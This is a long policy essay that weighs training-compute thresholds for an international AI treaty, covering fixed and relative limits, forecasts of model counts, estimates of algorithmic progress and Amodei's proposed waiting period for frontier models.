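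The navies also used the exceptions. Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons didn't count towards a country's total, so Japan designed the Ryūjō to stay below that limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 ended the exemption before the ship was finished. The United States was converting two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers, which the Washington Naval Treaty allowed at up to 33,000 tons each. It used a separate clause, on protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack, to add 3,000 tons to each.

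AI developers would probably behave similarly, planning runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP to avoid inspection and interpreting every exception broadly. The good record on battleships is a weaker guide because a battleship took years to build in a dockyard that foreign observers could watch, while a thousand chips can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP to train. This was the first good evidence of how much compute its recent models had used. The figure appears in Kaplan's own post, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would weaken Anthropic's competitive position somewhat, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

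The statement doesn't name the models, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more. Nesov considers 3 × 10^26 FLOP possible for Fable 5, and guesses that a developer using methods discovered since could match it with about 10^26. If both guesses are right, a ban at 10^26 would have stopped Anthropic from training Fable 5 but would now barely allow an equally capable model.

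A ban at 10^27, the level of Anthony Aguirre's backstop, would probably have stopped none of Anthropic's 2026 releases. A ban at 10^26 might have stopped a few of the largest models, but it could soon stop none. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even with no restriction on the pace of its internal research. Kaplan is an executive who wants governments and companies to use other measures, and Anthropic hasn't published the compute figures for individual models that outsiders would need to check his forecast. Still, the models released in 2026 make it plausible. Kaplan also says that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit on single runs would leave much of that compute unrestricted.

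A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have a much larger effect. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects a regulatory threshold at that level to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its models fall between the old threshold and the new one. This implies that several Claude models took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train. A ban at 10^25 would have prevented those models, rather than bringing them under supervision as a reporting threshold would.

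The disclosure also makes 10^24 look less cautious. MIRI described its limit as far below the frontier, but most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26, or 100 times that limit, and Anthropic says many used considerably less. Better algorithms could close this gap sooner than the larger one outsiders had imagined.

backslashN calls this really bad news for most of the proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, known as Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than its authors thought, smaller and better-hidden groups will do. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

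Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, which the disclosure doesn't reveal. That is correct, so a high limit could still prevent superintelligence if building it takes 10^28 FLOP. But a treaty meant to stop models from improving beyond those of 2026 would need a limit below 10^27 FLOP, and very probably below 10^26, because the disclosure shows that developers were already advancing the frontier with less.

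## Can the limit be set relative to an existing frontier model?

A treaty could name an existing model and forbid anyone to train a more powerful one, instead of stating a number. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, similarly called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, but it didn't define "more powerful". It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly.

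The phrase could refer to compute, since the letter endorses an OpenAI statement about limiting the growth of compute used for new models. It could also refer to ability, because the signatories worry about systems becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", or to danger, because they want proof that advanced systems are safe.

These readings give different answers for real models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a sixth of the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, so a limit set at GPT-4's compute would have allowed it. But its developer reported test results comparable to those of GPT-4o, a stronger successor to GPT-4, so a limit set at GPT-4's test scores would have forbidden it. A model can also become more dangerous without much more compute or higher scores, for example if somebody strips its safeguards.

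Of the three, only compute is known before training starts, so a relative ban on training would probably have to use it.

### A named model, a fraction or a ranking

Suppose the largest run so far took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use this figure for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model released in 2023. A treaty could cap new runs at the compute of that named model:

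new run ≤ compute of the named model = 5 × 10^25 FLOP

It could instead allow a fixed fraction of the largest run so far. With a fraction of one tenth:

new run ≤ 0.1 × (5 × 10^25) = 5 × 10^24 FLOP

Or it could forbid any run large enough to enter the top few. If the five largest runs took 5, 4, 2, 1.5 and 1 × 10^25 FLOP, a rule protecting the top three would be:

new run < third-largest run so far = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

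A regulator who wanted to inspect large models rather than ban them would use the same formulas but impose duties on training runs above the threshold.

Ranking developers instead of models works for inspection but not for a ban. If the three developers with the largest runs had to stop, the fourth could legally train a bigger model than any of theirs. It would then enter the top three, and the developer it displaced could train again. The developers could keep overtaking one another, and the frontier would keep advancing.

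### Under a ban, the reference stops moving

Where training continues, a threshold set as a fraction of the largest run rises with the frontier. Kumar and Manning cite four- to fivefold annual growth in the compute used for frontier models. At a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, the largest run would go from 5 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP in two years, and a reporting threshold at one tenth of it would go from 5 × 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. A rising threshold may suit a regulator who cares mainly about the newest models.

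If a ban sets the limit at one tenth of the record training run, nobody may train above 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody can set a new record and the limit stays where it is. A limit based on a ranking of models becomes fixed for the same reason, and a limit tied to a named model is fixed from the start because that model's training compute doesn't change.

The limit would keep rising only if the multiplier were greater than one. If every run could be 20 per cent larger than the largest before it, thirteen record runs in a row would raise the limit more than tenfold. Developers could complete those runs quickly, so a treaty meant to slow growth rather than ban it would need to set the increase per year rather than per run. Allowing 50 per cent more each year, for example, would give a limit of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP after two years.

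A violator or a country outside the treaty could also raise the limit. If one of them trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a limit set at one tenth of the largest run would rise to 5 × 10^25, and every member could legally use ten times as much compute as before. Drafters could avoid this by counting only lawful runs, but that would again make the limit a fixed number.

None of these rules corrects for better algorithms. On the older estimate that MIRI cites, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would match an original run of 4.5 × 10^25, so the ban at one tenth would allow a model almost as capable as the reference. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a related objection to using compute alone to pace development, from a commenter at METR,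 an organisation that evaluates AI models. The commenter attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute.

### How many models would each threshold catch?

Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would pass fixed and relative thresholds by 2028 if training continued. They used data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They assumed that the compute used for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They also assumed that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to past patterns. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90 per cent of the training compute. Because the largest run's share of each year's total is hard to predict,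 they varied that share across 1,000 simulations, mostly between 5 and 50 per cent.

The table gives their median forecasts, with the 90 per cent interval for the last year.

| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
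| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9 to 56 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7 to 35 |

Fixed and relative thresholds differ less than they appear to, because the fixed rows are cumulative while the relative row counts only each year's new models. Counted by year, new models above 10^25 FLOP would still roughly double, from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the relative count hardly changes.

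A steady count of models above the threshold helps an agency that has to inspect each one, because it can plan its staffing. The count matters much less under a ban, when nobody should be training such models, and the forecast is more useful as a rough guide to how much work would stop. Based on the median forecasts, a ban at 10^26 FLOP from the start of 2027 would prevent about 57 releases in two years.

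Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the method's interval. They overstate this result when they call it considerable evidence for the forecast, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. The database also leaves out obscure models, so their median forecasts are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier.

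In April 2025, Epoch AI knew of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models stayed below 10^26. This is only partial evidence, since other companies may have used more compute, but it suggests that the forecast of 24 models above that level may be too high. An outside count based on poor estimates of each model's compute couldn't show whether the forecast was right.

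### The reference model's compute is usually secret

A relative limit depends on those same estimates, and the figures for Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 both come from outsiders. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

If negotiators named a model that they believed was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but the true figure was 10^26, inspectors would approve runs three times larger than intended. The model's developer would know the true figure but might overstate it to leave more room for its next model, or understate it to hold rivals below a level it had already reached.

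Inspectors could examine the developer's records before the treaty was signed, using the same counting rules as for new runs. But once they had an audited figure, the treaty could state that figure instead of naming the model.

### Would the limit entrench the leaders?

Whoever already holds the reference model gains from a rule that stops others from surpassing it. Thompson (2026) similarly argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that a slowdown in frontier development would be strategically useful to the leading laboratories, even if they are sincere. The best-known precedent among states is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India has never joined and objects that the treaty discriminates against latecomers.

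Defenders of a relative limit can reply that any cap preserves some advantage. A fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would also leave some companies with larger models than anyone else could train, unless the treaty stopped them from using those models. This is a fair reply, but a lower, more cautious cap preserves a larger advantage. A cap equal to the reference run lets every rival use as much compute as the leader did. With a cap at one tenth of that compute, rivals would have to wait for better algorithms before they could catch up.

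*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over China rarely exceeds six to twelve months. Under a strict cap, a lead of a few months could last for years. Members could reduce that lead by withdrawing the largest models from use or by giving one another access to them. The owners would resist either step, and wider access would also spread any risks those models carry.

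### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026) wants to use a relative trigger for something much milder than a ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines an American law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and pacing the frontier more generally. According to Parekh, the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and the fifth element would block models whose capabilities had advanced faster than their safety and security.

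The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version with each model that advances the frontier, though its staff may still use the model for safety and security work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has also delayed pre-training of its next generation by at least six weeks.

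#### Measuring "significantly greater"

Whether the limit can be set relative to an existing frontier model depends heavily on the measure used to compare models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores. A limit based on loss would have let OpenAI use o3 in its research at once, while one based on capability scores would probably have made the company wait.

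The wait is supposed to slow AI research done by AI, so it would make more sense to measure how much a new model speeds up that research. Anthropic has proposed publishing the share of its research and development that AI performs. But that share would reflect a new model's contribution only after staff had begun to use the model, which the rule forbids. Evaluators could instead give the new model and its predecessor the same research problems and compare the results.

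The law would also need to say which earlier model to compare with. Suppose a rise of eight points on the capability index triggered the wait. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored three points above 3.5, and 3.7 scored about seven above 3.6, so neither release would have triggered it, even though 3.7 was about ten points above 3.5. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait would prevent this. But if each company's models were compared only with its own, a company that was behind would have to wait before using a model no better than its rivals' existing ones.

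*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing by a specified level of capability rather than by a step up from an earlier model. This avoids having to choose a baseline, but someone still has to choose the level and a test for it.

#### How much time would the wait buy?

Forecasters expect the wait to delay AI development by months, less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped to gain from pacing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates assume the wait applies to every incremental improvement, so a trigger that caught only large steps would probably cause a shorter delay.

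Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly weaker. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their broad agreement adds little confidence in the results.

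Critics of the plan mostly want a longer delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits over six model generations would add up to only 84 days, and wants Anthropic to stop. Lifland thinks the trial is useful practice but wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to go further, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

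A vague trigger does less damage in a rule that delays internal use of a new model than in a ban on training. A company that waits unnecessarily loses two or three months of internal use. Evaluators can also test the finished model before deciding whether the rule applies, whereas a ban on training has to apply before the model exists.

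## How fast do better algorithms weaken a fixed limit?

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. As it improves, a limit that never changes lets developers build better and better models. Suppose the compute needed for any given capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a developer who obeys a limit of T operations can match a model that would have taken this much compute at the start:

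T × g^t

For example, if better algorithms cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model by a factor of g = 3 each year, and the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP, a legal run after two years can match a model that originally needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes two ways better algorithms undermine a treaty. Someone could eventually train a dangerous model using less compute than the threshold. The compute needed could also fall so far that a group of chips too small to monitor would be enough, or in the extreme case a single consumer graphics card. How soon either happens depends on g, the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of g vary widely.

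### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

When MIRI chose its limit, it used a figure of 3× a year for algorithmic progress, taken from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that allowed algorithms to improve with time. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). The tests measured how well models predicted text, so the estimate covers only pre-training.

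Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability more broadly. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale, and assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute in this way:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, using twelve models from three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

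g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on k. It is 4× a year using Llama 2 alone and 20× using Llama 3.1 alone, and the full range is 1× to 50×. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, based on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author identified the models that successively lowered the training compute needed to reach that score, then fitted a line through them to measure how fast the required compute fell. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average using weights the author chose by judgement was almost 60×. Individual rates ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year because some lines rested on very few models. The author expected a rate of 20× for the following year,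 with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

One critic objected that this result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both had used a lot of compute for their level of ability, so later developers could match them with far less without discovering anything new. When the author repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. The critic accepted that the objection had been wrong, but still thought the fall in the average was large for removing two models, and preferred the median. For the year to September 2026, the author predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's models, and the critic predicted a similar fall of about 13-fold.

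The critic's other doubts are harder to dismiss. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and many newer models reason at length before they answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of a Qwen model released seven and a half months earlier and outperformed it, but it writes much longer answers. Part of the work had moved from training to inference. Someone measuring scientific progress might want to subtract the gain from longer answers, but it still matters under a treaty that limits only training compute, because the developer has reached the higher score within the limit.

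Epoch AI's newsletter reviews the published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, whose uncertainty ranges together span 1.1× to 300× a year. The author, who also worked on the 2024 estimate, has a best guess of 10× for all training, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×, but says the guess might be different on another day. The newsletter also describes a serious criticism by the economist Parker Whitfill, that the 2024 method treats every laboratory's algorithms as equally good at any given date. Correcting for this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

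### What a fixed limit would allow

The time until a legal run can match one that originally took 100 times as much compute is ln(100) / ln(g). The table applies this formula to the main estimates.

| Yearly gain, g | Compute needed halves every | After two years, a 10^24 run matches an original run of | Years until a 10^22 run matches today's 10^24 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 |
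| 6× | 4.6 months | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 |
| 16× | 3 months | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 |
| 60× | 2 months | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.1 |

If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, it would take about four years before a week-long run on 16 H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could match a model trained today with 10^24 FLOP. At 60× a year, it would take 13 months. The times in the last column also apply to a legal run of 10^24 FLOP matching today's run of 10^26 FLOP, since that gap is also a factor of 100.

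MIRI's allowance for a delay of one to two years before the agreement takes effect assumed that algorithms would improve 3× a year, so the higher rates would also make it too small. At 16× a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after that delay would match a 2025 run of 1.6 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A limit set well below the frontier could therefore be level with it when the treaty takes effect.

### Catching up is easier than moving ahead

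MIRI's 60× figure describes how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already demonstrated. Followers know that the goal is reachable, can often read how others reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Differences between companies can also look like progress under MIRI's method. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the scores in MIRI's data. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with perhaps a tenth of the compute, a gap too large to come from a week of better algorithms.

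The catch-up rate is the right rate for predicting when small groups could reproduce the models of 2026. It is much less useful for predicting when a legal training run could first produce something more capable than any existing model, which is what a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent.

Distillation is one reason for the difference. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate, while MIRI included them, reasoning that developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can. MIRI's choice seems right for a treaty that leaves older models in use. But a student model learns from a teacher model that already has the ability being taught. If nobody may train stronger teachers, distillation can bring models trained with little compute up towards the level of the best existing ones, but it should contribute less and less as they approach that level.

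Better data may matter even more than distillation. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so a gain of 10× a year would make it about a million times more efficient. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the two models' designs probably differ too little to explain that, and most of the gain may have come from better training data, such as carefully filtered text and text written by other models.

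*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, reaches a similar view. It estimates that, apart from two large changes discussed below, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain. As a check, it considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. The essay tentatively splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from using the hardware better, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better data.

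Only the last two reduce the number of operations, so only they would weaken a compute limit. Together they reduce it 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year. This breakdown is a rough guess about one small model, but it shows how costs can fall dramatically even when g is modest. Prices for using AI are an even less reliable guide. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of a given level of performance has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, partly because of better chips and competition between sellers.

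### Some improvements work only at large scale

In all of these estimates, g is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy level of accuracy, and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew with the size of the run, and extrapolating gives a 352-fold advantage at about 10^22 FLOP, the compute they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

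One estimate is that better algorithms made training about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling (a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data) for 3.7, and all the other improvements counted for 2.6. Spread over eleven years, 2.6× is about 9 per cent a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take 53 years. That rate is surely too low for a treaty drafter to rely on, since it leaves out better data, post-training and every discovery since 2023. The large figures are also shaky, because they extrapolate from runs below 10^18 FLOP to runs ten thousand times larger.

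The finding still matters for a ban, because much of the measured progress may come from using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Each year's model looks 63 per cent more efficient than the last when the baseline is an LSTM, but when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, every model is twice as efficient as the baseline and there is no yearly progress. A treaty that stopped training runs from growing would remove this kind of gain. A method that works well at 10^26 FLOP might also do very little at 10^23.

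How much this would lower g is disputed. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. With the first year's methods, the better model would have needed 10^26, so the company reports a gain of 3.3×. At 10^25 FLOP, however, the new methods would only have matched a run of 2.5 × 10^25 with the old ones, a gain of 2.5×. At that yearly rate, a hundredfold gain would take 5 years instead of 3.8. Davidson thinks companies measure their progress often enough to keep the correction small. A ban at 10^24 FLOP could require a larger correction, because it would not only stop compute growth but also cut frontier developers to a small fraction of the compute they use now.

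Developers might also adapt to the limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. Under a lasting limit, they would have a strong reason to look for methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do. Past data can't show how much they would find, since the best-funded researchers have never had to look for such methods.

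### Research when large experiments stop

A compute limit could also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a MIRI study, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some of these needed many chips for a short time.

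Researchers could still have made about half of the innovations if a rule had limited each project to eight H100s or to the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. MIRI's draft would allow more compute than either limit, even for unmonitored work. Its compute limits alone would therefore do little to stop such discoveries, and Barnett concludes that a treaty would also need other measures. The draft includes such measures in its separate restrictions on research.

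The study may understate how much compute research needs, because it leaves out failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method holds up in large models. The compute used to develop new innovations was also growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation among those needing substantial compute would take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level would begin to constrain this research. But researchers with less compute would probably plan their experiments more carefully.

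Gundlach and colleagues add a reason to expect a slowdown. Researchers confined to small training runs may never notice a method that helps only in large ones. Chinchilla scaling is a likely example, because the earlier mistake made little difference until models became very large. Missing such a method would matter little to anyone who obeyed the limit, but it could matter a lot to a government that later broke the treaty and wanted to know which methods to use at full scale.

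Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, predict a much stronger effect. They assume that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments, and that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out:

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Growth in algorithmic efficiency depends on how much compute is used for experiments, how strongly progress responds to that compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute and capability both keep growing at steady rates, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In one forecast based on OpenAI's expected spending, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

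The same equation shows what might happen if a treaty froze research compute altogether. Suppose efficiency is improving at 3× a year on the day of the freeze. If ideas never got harder to find, a hundredfold gain would still take 4.2 years. With β at 0.25 it would take about 8 years, with β at 0.5 about 16, and with β at 1 about 90. These values of β are only illustrative, but they show that how long a fixed limit lasts could depend more on how quickly ideas get harder to find than on today's value of g.

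Whitfill and colleagues support their model by showing that performance rises with compute in much the same way in two families of AI models. They don't consider this evidence decisive, and it doesn't test the most important assumption here, that a shortage of compute, rather than of researchers, holds back progress.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems can do much of the research, the past relationship between compute and progress may no longer hold. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since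 October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

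METR measured capability rather than efficiency, so its figure isn't an estimate of g. But if algorithms improved twice as fast, each year would bring two years' worth of gains, which would square g. A rate of 3× a year would become 9×, and a hundredfold gain would take 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

Whether this could continue under a treaty depends on how much of the speed-up needed extra compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips to test their ideas. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, and concludes that the case for restricting research compute is stronger. The calculation uses a simple model of the pace of research:

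pace ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, cutting research compute to a tenth would slow algorithmic progress to about 35 per cent of its previous pace. To make up the loss, AI would have to multiply researchers' work by 6.6. That would be a large increase, but treaty drafters couldn't safely rule it out if members kept using and improving AI systems that do research.

A limit on the size of each training run wouldn't produce such a cut by itself. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a company could use the chips it had reserved for a 10^26 FLOP run to do ten thousand legal experiments of 10^22 FLOP each, which might even speed up its search for methods that work at small scale. To reduce g substantially, a treaty would also have to restrict the total compute available for AI research, or the research itself.

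## Must the threshold be lowered over time, and who would lower it?

A limit stated in operations holds capability down only while algorithms stand still. To keep forbidding the same capability while better algorithms cut the compute it needs by a factor g each year, the limit has to fall at the same rate:

limit after t years = T / g^t

With the threefold yearly gain that MIRI used, a threshold starting at 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 1.2 × 10^22 after four. With a sixteenfold yearly gain, it would have to drop to 3.9 × 10^21 after two years.

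The argument for lowering the limit is strongest when the aim is to freeze progress. A treaty meant only to prevent superintelligence can let capability rise for a while, provided the danger level is far enough away. Lowering the limit would also hold back developers who comply, which the formula doesn't account for. Under MIRI's draft, they may use only methods that predate the agreement, so better algorithms couldn't make up for the lost compute. A university that trained a language model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP in the first year would be limited to about a third as much in the second, and would probably get a worse model. A developer hiding both its training run and its methods would ignore the new limit as well as the old one.

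### Ways to keep the number fixed

Negotiators could start by setting the threshold well below the compute a dangerous model would need. If such a model would take M times the permitted compute with today's methods, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the margin lasts ln(M) / ln(g) years. Making the margin ten times wider adds 2.1 years if g is 3, but only ten months if g is 16. To estimate how long a margin will last, negotiators would need to know roughly how much compute a dangerous model takes today.

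Governments could instead try to reduce g by restricting research. Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods designed to evade the thresholds, and the design of better AI chips. Officials would sort this research into a controlled category, which they would monitor, and a banned one, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

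Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also think an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute. Lowering the limit each year could keep up with steady progress but would come too late for a jump, which is the best argument for also restricting research.

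If the restrictions reduced g from 3 to 1.2, a hundredfold gain would take 25 years instead of about four. That assumes governments can suppress both ideas and large experiments. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development, so watching most of them may be feasible. But they accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. The ban would also have to cover research done by existing AI systems. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that those systems were capable enough to matter much, but METR's later findings at Anthropic make that view hard to maintain.

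The list of approved techniques backs up the research ban, because an unlisted method in a monitored run suggests that somebody has done forbidden research. If inspectors can recognise new methods, including new ways of preparing data, g stays close to 1 for every declared run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the ban threshold can stay where it is.

The list doesn't cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, a gap that MIRI accepts as a gamble. If developers secretly made training three times more efficient each year, then after about four years a run just below 10^22 FLOP could match a 10^24 FLOP run that used the approved methods. So if the list works, the monitoring threshold needs lowering more than the prohibition threshold does.

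The last option is to leave the threshold unchanged and accept that the pause will end. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, though they allow that five years might reduce the risk substantially. If training efficiency triples each year, then after five years a run at the 10^24 limit would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of the ban, which is more than most of the Claude models of 2026 took. Choosing a short pause means assuming that researchers will have learned to control such models by then, and that companies won't resume the race with more chips and a stock of untried ideas.

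### How low can the limit go?

A falling limit is useful only while governments can detect the runs it forbids. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, the largest group of chips allowed outside monitored sites has to shrink as training needs less compute. If efficiency triples each year, the draft's allowance of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one soon after two and a half years. They already expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

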